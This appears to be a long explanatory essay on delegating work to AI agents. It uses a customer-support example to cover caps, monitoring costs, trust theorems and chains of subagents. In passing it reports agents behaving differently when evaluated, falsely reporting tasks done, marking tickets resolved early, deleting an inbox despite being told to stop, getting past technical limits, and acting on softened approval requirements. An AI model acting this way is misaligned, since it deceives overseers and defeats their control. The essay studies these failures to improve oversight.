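Vetoes look better when the subordinate wants the same thing in every case. Suppose the ticket agent prefers to pay as much as possible. Under a £70 cap it would give everyone £70, for a loss of 0.123, which is worse than the loss from paying a flat £50. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) shows that no range of permitted choices can get such an agent to reveal what it knows, but a rule that lets the principal accept a proposal or fall back on an outside option can. An AI agent that has learned to maximise customer ratings could have this kind of preference, so the manager should check that its payments vary with the complaint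 before relying on a cap.

### Formal and real authority

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, control over decisions in practice. A manager who approves every payment has formal authority over payments but may have little real authority. Park (2026) writes in *Behavioural feasible set* that, on Aghion and Tirole's account, real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. In Deimen and Szalay's model, the informed party gets its way regardless of who has formal authority.

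If the ticket agent drafts 400 payments and the manager approves them in 20 minutes, the manager spends an average of three seconds on each. The manager has formal authority, but the agent in effect chooses the amounts. The company might do better to let the agent pay up to £70 without approval, because a cap limits each payment even if nobody reads the tickets.

The company that trained the model also has some authority. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, the stage at which a developer trains a model towards values such as safety and honesty. After alignment training, the model was substantially less able to change a recommendation when given a legitimate reason, such as a crisis or pressure from competitors. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least about as rigid, but Park could not isolate the cause without access to their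 earlier versions. A manager can narrow what an agent will do, but may be unable to widen it by rewording the instructions.

### When the subordinate can be wrong

The agent in Holmström's problem always knows the right amount, but a real agent will sometimes misjudge a complaint, and the case for watching less also depends on the subordinate being competent. If the agent's errors are random and average out to zero, the loss under full freedom is bias² plus variance, as in *The Hot Mess of AI*. With a bias of £10 and a typical error of £20, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, so delegating is still better than paying everyone £50. With a typical error of £30, the loss rises to 0.10, and paying everyone £50 is better.

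However, Anesi and Seidmann proved that a principal may do better with a subordinate that cannot tell some cases apart, when the bias is neither very small nor very large. Suppose the right amount to pay is £0, £30, £60 or £90, all equally likely, and the subordinate wants to pay £36 more than that. If the subordinate can tell all four cases apart, the principal does best by permitting only payments of £18, £54 and £78. The average squared error, with errors measured in pounds, is 342.

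An agent that couldn't tell the £0 cases from the £30 cases would need only two permitted payments, £24 and £78. It would pay £24 in both kinds of case and £78 in the others, and the average squared error would fall to 270. The better-informed agent would misuse the shorter list, because it would recognise the £30 cases and pay £78. The manager might therefore gain by hiding some details from the agent, but only if they are the right ones, and the manager would have to know the bias fairly precisely to choose them.

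Herrmann and colleagues analyse competence and divergence together, and ask when an AI system is aligned enough to delegate to. They describe an agent by three properties:

- **Accuracy:** how well its beliefs match the facts.
- **Alignment:** how closely its values match the principal's.
- **Reach:** which actions are available to it, and therefore which decisions it will face.

The simplest case has two possible states of the world and an agent that shares the principal's values. On the ticket task, suppose a missing parcel is either lost or late, and the manager thinks the two are equally likely. Sending a replacement is worth 1 if the parcel is lost and −1 if it is late. Telling the customer to wait is worth −1 if it is lost and 1 if it is late. The manager can't tell which it is, so both options are worth 0 to the manager on average.

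| What has happened | Agent's belief that it is lost | Agent's value for replacing | Agent's value for waiting | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel is lost | 80% | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | −0.6 | Replace |
| The parcel is late | 10% | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.8 | Wait |

The agent is never certain, but it makes the right choice in both states. Delegating is worth 1 and deciding alone is worth 0, so the manager should delegate.

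### Trusting an agent with every decision

It is much harder to justify delegating every possible decision. In 2021 Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved a theorem about when this is reasonable for a principal and an agent with the same values, which Herrmann and colleagues take as their starting point. The principal should be willing to delegate any decision if and only if the principal *totally trusts* the agent. This means that for every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

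E[*X*, given that the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*,

where E is the principal's own expectation. If the manager learns that the agent expects a choice to be worth at least £10, for example, the manager must then also expect it to be worth at least £10.

An agent can be useful without meeting this condition. Suppose that when it is 95 per cent sure a parcel is lost, the parcel is lost only 80 per cent of the time. If a correct replacement gains 1 and a mistaken one loses 1, the agent is right to send a replacement, because the average gain is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a mistaken one loses 9, the agent still sends it because it expects to gain 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, but the true average is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. The manager can therefore trust this agent with cheap replacements but not with expensive ones.

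Herrmann and colleagues then prove a second theorem, for an agent whose values may also differ. The principal should be willing to delegate every decision only if the agent shares every strict preference between actions that the principal would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and values. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the possible decisions include arbitrary combinations of actions.

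The condition is so strict because, as the proof shows, a single disagreement is enough to rule out delegating everything. If the principal and agent would still disagree about one pair of actions, such as offering a £20 or a £50 voucher for a late kettle, then there is a possible decision where those are the only options and the choice matters only if the agent has those particular beliefs and values. The principal would lose by delegating that decision.

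### Delegating one kind of decision

If a support agent handles only one kind of ticket, most of its possible disagreements with its manager will never come up, and those that do may not change what it chooses. The manager therefore doesn't need an agent that could run the whole company.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. The principal can open it and receive the contents, or leave it shut and receive nothing. The average is 2, so a principal acting alone opens the box every time. Before deciding, the agent learns one number that is not in the box. If it shared the principal's values, it would open the box only when the two remaining numbers had a positive average, which would raise the principal's average payoff to 2.33.

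In the example, the agent values opening the box at 4 more than the contents half the time, and at 3 less the other half. This lowers the principal's average to 1.92, so the principal does better not to delegate. The agent's extra knowledge adds 0.33, but the difference in values takes away slightly more. If the agent had valued opening the box at less than 1 above or below the contents, it would have made the same choices and the principal would have kept the whole gain. By contrast, an agent choosing compensation to the nearest pound with even a £1 bias would overpay slightly every time.

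The principal can also tolerate some disagreement about facts. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent half the time and 40 per cent the other half, and it always rains after the first forecast and never after the second. A principal who thinks rain is 50 per cent likely will face a bet that costs *x* and pays 1 if it rains. At *x* = 0.55 the principal would refuse, but the forecaster accepts after a 60 per cent forecast and gains 0.45. At *x* = 0.9 the forecaster always refuses, even when rain is certain, but so would the principal. Although the forecaster is badly underconfident, delegating this one kind of bet never makes the principal worse off, whatever the price.

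An agent's reach can matter as much as its accuracy. In another example, the principal and the agent have identical beliefs and values, but the principal can open only three boxes, whose best choices are worth 0.67 on average. The agent can open two more, and its average over all five is 1.9, so the principal would gain even after paying the agent a fee of 1. A ticket agent with access to the courier's tracking system could solve problems that the manager can't. But if it also had permission to delete customer accounts, some of its decisions could have much worse outcomes. The manager can often adjust an agent's reach by adding or removing a tool, which is easier than changing its values.

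### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

The manager is unlikely to know the agent's exact bias, but an upper limit on it is enough for a useful guarantee. If the bias is anywhere from £0 to £30, a £70 cap keeps every payment within £30 of the right amount. If the bias is actually £50, the average loss rises to 0.101, and the manager would have done better to pay everyone £50. A cap also doesn't stop an agent from paying too little, so the manager would need a minimum payment to prevent that.

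An AI agent may not have a stable bias. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties consistently maximise expected value, but acknowledge that this rarely holds for neural networks, whose preferences can change with the context. They argue that if delegating everything is hard to justify even for a consistent agent, it will be harder for an opaque and inconsistent one. The guarantee from the cap is less sensitive to this problem, because the agent's bias can change from one ticket to the next as long as it stays between £0 and £30.

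The principal may not know which cases will come up either. The £70 cap is the best rule if all amounts from £0 to £100 are equally likely, but *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose half the customers should get £40 and half should get £90, and the agent prefers to pay £10 too much. The manager can get every payment right by permitting only £40 and £90, because an agent that wants to pay £50 will choose £40 over £90. No cap does as well, because a cap high enough for the second group lets the agent overpay the first.

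He, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *Delegation without Priors* what a principal should do without knowing how common each case is. For any fixed rule and a bias *b* of up to 0.5, the worst-case loss is at least *b*². The cap at 1 − *b* achieves this minimum, because its error is never larger than *b*. So the manager can use the £70 cap without knowing how common each kind of complaint is, provided the right amounts lie between £0 and £100.

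He and colleagues found that choosing the limits at random can do better. The best such rule has a default payment that is always available, a gap just above it, and sometimes a further range of payments whose ends vary at random. They also proved that this rule remains the best when the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias. For a limit of £30, the rule reduces the worst expected loss from 0.090 to about 0.081. That gain seems too small to justify treating customers with identical complaints differently.

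The agent can also change which cases arise. If customers hear that it is generous, more of them may complain, including some whose kettles work. Herrmann and colleagues allow for this by letting the agent face a different set of decisions from the principal's, but the manager still has to estimate that set, and last month's tickets may be a poor guide to it.

All these results depend on a limit that the agent can't get around. Payment software can reject anything above £70, but the agent might send two payments of £50 or add a voucher, so the cap has to cover everything a customer receives. Some capable agents have got past technical limits, as OpenAI's did in the attack METR investigated. A cap in software is therefore strong protection only if the agent can't alter the software.

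The principal has to respect the limit as well. Alonso and Matouschek quote the remark that delegated decision rights are "loaned, not owned", since an owner can always overrule an employee afterwards. An employee who expects this may stop revealing what they know. In their model, a principal who can't credibly promise to leave decisions alone does best with a short menu of fixed options. A manager can make a more credible promise to an AI agent by writing the cap into the payment system, but can still change it later.

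The rule also needs a way to handle customers who should get more than £70. Suppose the agent may refer a ticket to the manager, who reads it and pays the right amount. With a bias of £30, the agent would rather pay £70 itself when the right amount is £60, but refer the ticket when the right amount is £90. It therefore refers exactly the tickets where the right amount is above £70, without being told to. The average loss falls from 0.054 to 0.045, and the manager reads 30 per cent of the tickets. Lowering the cap to £50 would reduce the loss to 0.027, but the manager would have to read half of them.

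## What monitoring is still needed

A £70 cap limits what the ticket agent can pay, but somebody still has to check whether the right customers are getting the money and whether their problems have been solved.

### What to check and who checks it

The manager could check the agent's steps by reading each reply before it goes out. The manager could check exceptions, reading only the tickets that involve a large refund or a threat to sue. Or the manager could check results, such as whether people with missing parcels now have them.

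Each of Falcone and Castelfranchi's four options for who does the checking has a weakness:

| Who checks | On the ticket task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | The manager reads the replies | It takes up the time that delegating was supposed to save |
| The subordinate | The agent confirms that a parcel has arrived before closing the ticket | An agent that misunderstood the task will probably misjudge the result in the same way |
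| A third party | A colleague or a second AI system reviews refunds | The checker also has to know the intent, and may share the agent's mistakes |
| Nobody | The manager assumes the replies are fine | Mistakes come to light only when a customer complains |

The choice can be implicit in people's roles or in how they have worked together. A manager who never mentions checking has probably chosen the last option without realizing it. The choice can also vary by action. For example, the agent might confirm every delivery itself while a colleague reviews refunds above £50.

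### Proceeding unless stopped

The US Navy's practice of *command by negation* falls between approving every step and checking results afterwards. A ship's captain tells the superior officer what the ship is going to do "unless otherwise directed", and then does it. The superior steps in only to object. The doctrine developed in the 1980s, when warfare had become too fast for one commander to direct every ship, and better communications let captains keep their superiors informed. But a superior who receives a constant stream of information may be tempted to interfere.

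For example, the ticket agent could announce at noon that it will refund 40 customers at three o'clock unless the manager objects. The agent doesn't have to wait for an answer, but the manager may be silent only because they are in a meeting. The arrangement works if the manager has time to read the announcement, can tell from it what is wrong, and can stop the refunds.

The last condition can fail. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Having the payment system hold the refunds until three o'clock would be safer than relying on the agent to obey the manager's objection.

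### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a piece of work contains a fault, *q* the chance that a check catches the fault, *L* the loss that catching it prevents, and *c* the cost of the check. On average, the check pays for itself when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 2 per cent of the agent's replies contain a serious mistake, a reader catches 80 per cent of them, each uncaught mistake costs the company £500, and reading a reply costs £5. Reading a reply then saves 0.02 × 0.8 × £500 = £8 on average, so the manager should have every reply read. If a clearer statement of intent halves the number of mistakes, the saving falls to £4 and reading every reply costs more than it saves. The two are equal when 1.25 per cent of replies, or one in 80, contain a serious mistake.

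Stating intent more clearly reduces the need for checking by lowering *p*, but it does little to reduce *L*. If a mistake could cost £50,000, reading every reply would pay even if only one in 8,000 contained a mistake.

The manager also has to know that *p* has fallen, which mainly means checking replies. If the reader catches 80 per cent of mistakes, the manager would need about 300 replies in a row with no mistake found to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1.25 per cent. Reading them costs £1,500. After that, a small random sample each week would give some warning if the rate rises again.

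The calculation assumes that the agent makes mistakes at the same rate whether or not anyone is watching. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which language models in controlled settings detected that they were being evaluated, or adapted their behaviour to the evaluation. Suppose the ticket agent makes mistakes in 1 per cent of the replies it expects someone to read and 4 per cent of the others. The manager measures an error rate of 1 per cent, values a check at £4, and stops reading. The agent then expects no reader, so its error rate rises to 4 per cent and each check would be worth £16.

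An agent may make fewer mistakes in tests than in ordinary work even without any deception, since goal misgeneralisation can have the same effect. The manager can estimate the agent's error rate more accurately by checking a random sample of replies it has already sent, without marking them as part of a test. Some mistakes will have reached customers by then, but the measured rate will be closer to the rate in ordinary work.

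### Severe faults can be the hardest to catch

Multiplying an average *q* by an average *L* can also mislead. Suppose 2 per cent of replies still contain a mistake, but most mistakes are minor and easy to see, and a few are severe and hard to see:

| Kind of mistake | Share of mistakes | Cost of each | Chance that a reader catches it | Benefit per reply read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 90% | £50 | 88% | £0.79 |
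| Severe | 10% | £4,550 | 8% | £0.73 |
| All | 100% | £500 on average | 80% on average | £1.52 |

The averages are the same as before, but reading a reply is now worth £1.52 instead of £8. A different check would still be worth £7.28 per reply if it caught 80 per cent of the severe mistakes. For example, software could compare every closed ticket with the legal department's list of holds.

There is some evidence that real failures follow this pattern. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities for cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 4,367 such posts describing 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 types. They call this classification MANDATE, after the initials of its seven groups. Eight types account for about three-quarters of the failures:

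| Type | What the agent does | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded or idle execution | Keeps running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Instruction violation | Ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Execution deviation | Departs from the expected plan | 11.5% |
| Execution misrepresentation | Reports actions it did not take | 10.3% |
| Resource inefficiency | Uses far more time or money than the task needs | 9.1% |
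| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Does work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Premature termination | Stops before the task is finished | 4.5% |
| Under-escalation | Takes a consequential action without asking | 4.2% |

One post describes an agent much like the support manager's. The user measured the agent by how quickly it resolved support tickets, and it learned to mark them as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. Failures of this kind, where the agent only appears to succeed, made up 1.9 per cent of the total.

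Between January 2025 and June 2026, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31.4 to 20.7 per cent of failures reported each month, while complaints about wasted resources and about agents stopping at the wrong time made up a growing share. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions, so users gave them larger tasks with more opportunities for waste. Because these figures are shares, part of the fall could reflect the growth in other complaints.

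Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users of AI agents about the 23 types, with 14 to 17 people rating each. The types participants rated more severe were generally the ones they thought would be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). For example, they rated bypassing security controls as severe and hard to notice.

These ratings measure what people expect to notice, which may differ from what they would actually notice. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than those who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. Some of the correlation may therefore come from unfamiliarity.

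The Reddit figures are also an unreliable measure of how often each failure happens. People choose to post about frustrating or unusual experiences, and they can't post about a failure they never noticed. More than half the posts came from two communities, and the sample leaned towards programming. The language model missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified. How often a failure type appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it. The participants were also unusual, since they used agents heavily and most worked in software or research.

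### When the agent's own report is false

A manager who checks results will often start with the agent's summary, which may be wrong. One Reddit user's agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user found that it had left one unchanged. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41 per cent said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

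Suppose the ticket agent fails to solve 50 of 1,000 problems, but reports only 30 as failures and the other 20 as solved. A manager who relies on these reports can catch at most 60 per cent of the failures, however carefully they read. Only about one in 50 reports of success is false, so a few spot checks will probably miss the false ones. Checking only exceptions has the same weakness if the agent decides which tickets to report as exceptions.

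The manager therefore needs evidence from sources other than the agent. Mittal and colleagues recommend that software provide screenshots or short video replays of what happened, because users otherwise have to trust the agent's account or search through a long log. For the ticket agent, the courier's delivery records and the company's payment records would serve the same purpose. A grateful message from a customer is weaker evidence, since the agent can influence what customers write.

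### Supervising several robots at once

A principal who doesn't have to direct every step should be able to supervise more subordinates. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested this in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, using RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots through a simple version of Playbook, an interface Miller helped develop. They could choose a "play", such as patrolling the border, and leave the robots to carry it out, or send individual robots to particular points.

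In the first experiment, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they could switch between plays and manual control, though this slightly increased their workload. Both results support delegation, but the second also suggests that the principal should still be able to direct the details.

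The third experiment compared eight interfaces. Some restricted participants to one kind of command, and others let them choose how abstract a command should be or how many robots should follow it. The flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight.

Furukawa's explanation, in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, is that choosing among more options takes attention, and operators have less of it to spare with eight robots. Furukawa simulated the operators' workload and got results close to participants' ratings. The explanation is therefore consistent with the data, but the simulation is weak evidence that it is correct, because it assumed that people would have to intervene more often with eight robots and would take longer to choose among more options.

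The thesis *How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams* (2023) compared assigning tasks, choosing plays and stating goals as ways to direct an AI teammate in a simulated kitchen. It varied how impaired the teammate's abilities were, and measured performance, trust, people's sense of control and whom they held responsible. Each method had strengths and weaknesses, so the experiment gives no general reason to prefer stating goals to giving more detailed instructions.

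### How people check AI agents

People who use coding agents seem to approve fewer steps as they gain experience, but to intervene more often while the agent is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, which at the time asked permission for each action by default. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with no loss of care. That is plausible, although people who don't approve actions in advance also have more occasions to interrupt.

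People who stop approving each action may not lose much protection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests to take a single action but reject 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans. Most single actions are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But when Anthropic put one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests shown to each of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6 per cent rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

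If the ticket agent's mistakes were caught at these rates, with *p* still at 2 per cent and *L* at £500, a human approval would be worth £1.36 and an automatic check £8.90. Asking for more approvals can also make each one less valuable, but the inspection rule doesn't include this effect because *q* is fixed. The testers were not working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also sells the product these results favour.

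In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default in Claude Code for several subscription types. This is Falcone and Castelfranchi's third-party option. The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

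A third party that only refers doubtful cases to the principal may help much less. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the participants had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. In one group, an AI model referred all seven to the participants, who still approved 46 per cent of them. People who had to approve every action let through 40 per cent.

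A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and let through 60 per cent of the seven. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They answered fewer requests than people who approved every action, but Yan found no reliable time saving after including the time spent setting rules. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. Yan also assigned all the later recruits to the third group, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully randomised one.

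People who check an agent's results carefully do not seem to check its steps more carefully. About half the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent can read a password or delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code, but only 20 per cent of the developers said they logged or audited its actions. The developers were describing their own behaviour, so they may be less careful than they reported.

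Developers mostly watch for agents failing to follow their intent. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupted agents, 65 per cent said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34 per cent said it was about to run a risky command.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people set limits beforehand, watch the work live or review it afterwards, depending on the risk, their trust in the agent and how much time they have. The researchers warn software designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. They also want users to be able to say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. If the manager refuses a £60 refund without saying which, the agent may offer a £60 voucher instead.

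### When checking results is enough

Tomašev and colleagues describe two properties of a task that help decide whether to check its steps or its results. *Verifiability* is how easily someone can tell whether the outcome is right. A mathematical proof can be highly verifiable, while open-ended research is hard to verify and needs either a trusted subordinate or labor-intensive oversight. *Reversibility* is how fully someone can undo the task's effects. A manager can discard a draft email but cannot unsend one that a customer has read.

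| The outcome is | Example on the ticket task | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify and easy to reverse | Labelling each ticket by product | Check a sample of the results |
| Easy to verify but hard to reverse | Deleting a customer's account | Check before the agent acts |
| Hard to verify but easy to reverse | Closing a ticket as solved | Give the customer time to reopen it, then check a sample |
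| Hard to verify and hard to reverse | Sending safety advice about the faulty kettles | Have an expert approve the wording first |

Reversibility affects the inspection rule because a late check prevents only part of the loss. If *r* is the share of the loss that the company can still avoid, the benefit is *p* × *q* × *r* × *L*. Suppose 2 per cent of replies promise the wrong delivery date, and each mistake costs £500. Someone reading the replies before they are sent might catch only half of the mistakes, because a wrong date looks as plausible as a right one. That check is worth £5 per reply. Checking the courier's records later might catch 90 per cent. If an apology and a correction then avoid 80 per cent of the loss, the later check is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.8 × £500 = £7.20 per reply, and software can do it for almost nothing. But if the agent has permanently deleted a customer's account,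 *r* is close to zero, and even a perfect check afterwards is worth almost nothing.

Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. If so, principals could drop most step-by-step checks and concentrate on a few actions. But an AI model made the estimate by classifying single actions, and nearly half of those were in software engineering, where people can undo many changes. The ticket agent sends emails to customers all day, and Anthropic gives such an email as an example of an irreversible action.

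The manager can make more of the agent's work reversible. Replies could wait in an outbox for an hour, and the system could suspend accounts for 30 days before deleting them. A delay helps only if someone or something checks the work before the delay ends. Wu and colleagues found that more than half of the developers who said what would make them give agents more autonomy mentioned firmer limits, a clearer view of what the agent is doing or a way to undo its actions.

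The company can't take back the kettle advice or easily judge it by its results, so the manager can separate the decision from the routine work. A safety engineer approves one message, and the agent sends it unchanged to all 300 owners. If the review takes an hour and costs £60, that is 20p per owner. The engineer also reads one message carefully instead of approving 300 in a row.

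## Chains of delegation and responsibility for the result

An agent that sends the safety engineer's message to 300 kettle owners only has to copy it, but most hand-offs require restating the job. The support manager tells the ticket agent to clear the backlog, the ticket agent briefs a subagent on late parcels, and that subagent may ask another to write to the courier. Each restatement can lose part of what the company wanted.

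### How the losses add up

If each hand-off independently keeps the intent with probability 0.9, three hand-offs keep it with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to a loss of 3 per cent per hand-off, giving a total loss of about 14 per cent over five hand-offs and 26 per cent over ten.

Real hand-offs are rarely independent, and the result depends on how they are connected:

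| How the hand-offs are connected | Assumption | Chance that the intent survives three |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Each keeps it 90% of the time | 73% |
| Some jobs are harder to explain than others | Half the jobs survive each hand-off 100% of the time, half 80% | 76% |
| All the risk is in the first restatement | 90%, then 100%, then 100% | 90% |
| Each brief is vaguer than the one before | 90%, then 80%, then 70% | 50% |
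| Later agents can repair a bad brief | Each keeps a good brief 90% of the time and repairs a bad one 50% of the time | 84% |

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, found a result close to the third row. Language models passed on a brief containing twelve facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines, six times in a row. A strong model kept at least 97 per cent of the facts in every format, and most of the losses occurred when it first converted the brief into that format. A small 1.5-billion-parameter model kept only 61 to 82 per cent.

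Errors also persisted. When Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third hand-off, the wrong name survived three more hand-offs in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the brief gave the right name, so the models could not correct it.

This is encouraging for chains of capable agents, but Zeng had told the models to pass on everything. An orchestrator has to decide what each subagent needs, and it can choose badly even if it copies perfectly.

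### What agents lose when they brief each other

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes an orchestrator that delegated programming to a subagent, which saw only what the orchestrator wrote to it. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9 per cent), the orchestrator had the name of a data field that the program needed but did not pass it on. When the task was to check contracts and other documents for compliance, these builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others.

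Delegating through an orchestrator can also introduce errors. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on looking up facts, such as the publication years of five books. Either one agent searched the web itself, or an orchestrator without web access gave each item to a subagent that could search. Both arrangements got 77 per cent right when the facts were old enough for the models to have seen them in training. For newer facts, the single agent got 75 per cent right and the orchestrator with subagents got 66 per cent.

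Part of the reason was that the orchestrators filled in missing information with guesses. For a question about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title, and the subagent correctly returned 2015. Whenever an orchestrator added an author's name to a request about one of the new books, the name was wrong.

An agent can disregard a limit even when the hand-off mentions it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing agent correctly identified a step required before work could continue, such as a security approval. A model then wrote a hand-off, and a third agent chose an action after seeing the hand-off but not the original policy. In one example, the hand-off described the missing approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The third agent acknowledged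 that the approval was missing and tried to send the document anyway.

After several rounds of compression, 97 per cent of hand-offs no longer presented the requirement as binding, and the third agent chose a forbidden action in 32 per cent of cases. It chose one in 61 per cent of cases when the hand-off left the problem for somebody else to deal with, and in none when the hand-off stated the requirement directly. In a further test on damaged hand-offs, restoring the full requirement cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85 per cent to zero.

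Sun and colleagues deliberately set up the conditions that weakened the requirements, and their third agent normally proceeded despite a caveat, so the percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary work. Stating the requirement as an instruction is still worthwhile because it takes little effort. The ticket agent should tell its subagents "do not close these 12 tickets until the legal department releases them", which is much harder to disregard than "some tickets may have legal issues".

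Information also gets lost when subagents report back. Stojanovska and colleagues found that when a website refused access, single agents still answered 73 per cent of the affected questions correctly, while systems that delegated to subagents answered 52 to 54 per cent correctly. A single agent could see which page had failed and try another, while an orchestrator saw only the subagent's final answer. Telling subagents to report such failures helped only a little. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared 600 runs in which agents had to use subagents with 600 in which they could not. Agents with subagents read more of the material, but when a review was incomplete, their reports still tended to mislead readers about how much they had covered.

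### The two-levels rule

The US Army's remedy is that soldiers two levels down should understand a commander's intent. A company commander is supposed to know what both the battalion commander and the brigade commander above want. If the battalion's order is garbled or out of date, the company commander can check it against the brigade's intent, which makes the chain more like the last row of the table.

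Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with AI agents in *The Decomposition Tax*. They split the work on each mathematics problem into a series of stages, each a separate call to the same language model. In one version, every stage after the first received only the previous stage's message. In the other, every stage also received the original problem. On one set of problems, gemma-3-12B got 15 per cent right in the first version and 55.5 per cent in the second. It got 79.5 per cent right when it worked on each problem in a single call.

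Where a single call was clearly better than the chain, showing the model the original problem typically closed 63 per cent of the gap. A copy of the problem with nearly all its words blanked out brought no improvement, so extra text alone does not explain the gain. Changing what the first stage passed on also helped. The model lost 36.5 points by not seeing the original when the first stage was asked to list the quantities, but only 7 when it was also asked for the relationships between them.

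Seeing the original problem also helps later stages catch mistakes. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers planted a wrong value in the first stage's message. With one model, accuracy was about 21 per cent when each later stage saw only the previous stage's message, and 60 per cent when they all saw the original problem too. Showing the problem only to the stage that received the wrong value raised accuracy to 53 per cent.

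These results support the principle behind the rule, although the models were small and a mathematics problem is much easier to state completely than a company's wishes. They also suggest that agents should see more than two levels up. Under the rule, the last agent in a long chain would see only the two statements directly above it, and both could contain the same early mistake. Soldiers can't memorise every order up to the top, but an AI agent can quickly read the manager's original paragraph. In the mathematics experiment, showing the problem to every stage typically increased the text the models read by only 17 per cent.

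A delegator can pass down the whole intent without passing down all of its authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that each agent's authority be no broader than that of the agent above it. For example, a subagent that traces parcels can be told why customers are leaving without being authorized to issue refunds.

Subordinates can be given the intent and still misunderstand it. The company commanders in Shattuck's study had the written intent of their battalion commander, just one level up, but often made the wrong decision.

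### Orders that nobody questions

A subordinate may also have access to the purpose of a task but never think about it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *zone of indifference* from the study of organisations. It means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought or moral scrutiny because it accepts the authority behind them. They argue that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone for current AI systems, and that a model complies with anything that doesn't clearly violate them.

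The danger grows with the length of the chain. Suppose the manager asks for a shorter queue by Friday. The ticket agent tells a subagent to find tickets that need no further work, and the subagent asks another to close every ticket with no message in the past 14 days. None of these instructions looks improper. But the customers waiting for replacement kettles haven't written in 14 days either, so the last agent closes their tickets. It could have noticed the problem only by asking what the instruction was for.

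Tomašev and colleagues also describe an *authority gradient*, a term from aviation for a gap in rank or experience wide enough to impede communication. The senior party overestimates what the junior party knows and gives too little detail, while the junior party is reluctant to object. A subagent trained to be agreeable could show the same reluctance.

Their remedy is "dynamic cognitive friction", which means that an agent should recognise when a request breaks no rule but is ambiguous enough in context to challenge or refer to a human. The proposal is untested, and applying it everywhere would interrupt a lot of work. If each of three agents questioned one instruction in ten, 27 per cent of jobs would stop at least once. It makes more sense to ask for this friction at particular points, such as before an agent closes a large group of tickets under a rule that the manager never wrote.

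### Subordinates who share an intent

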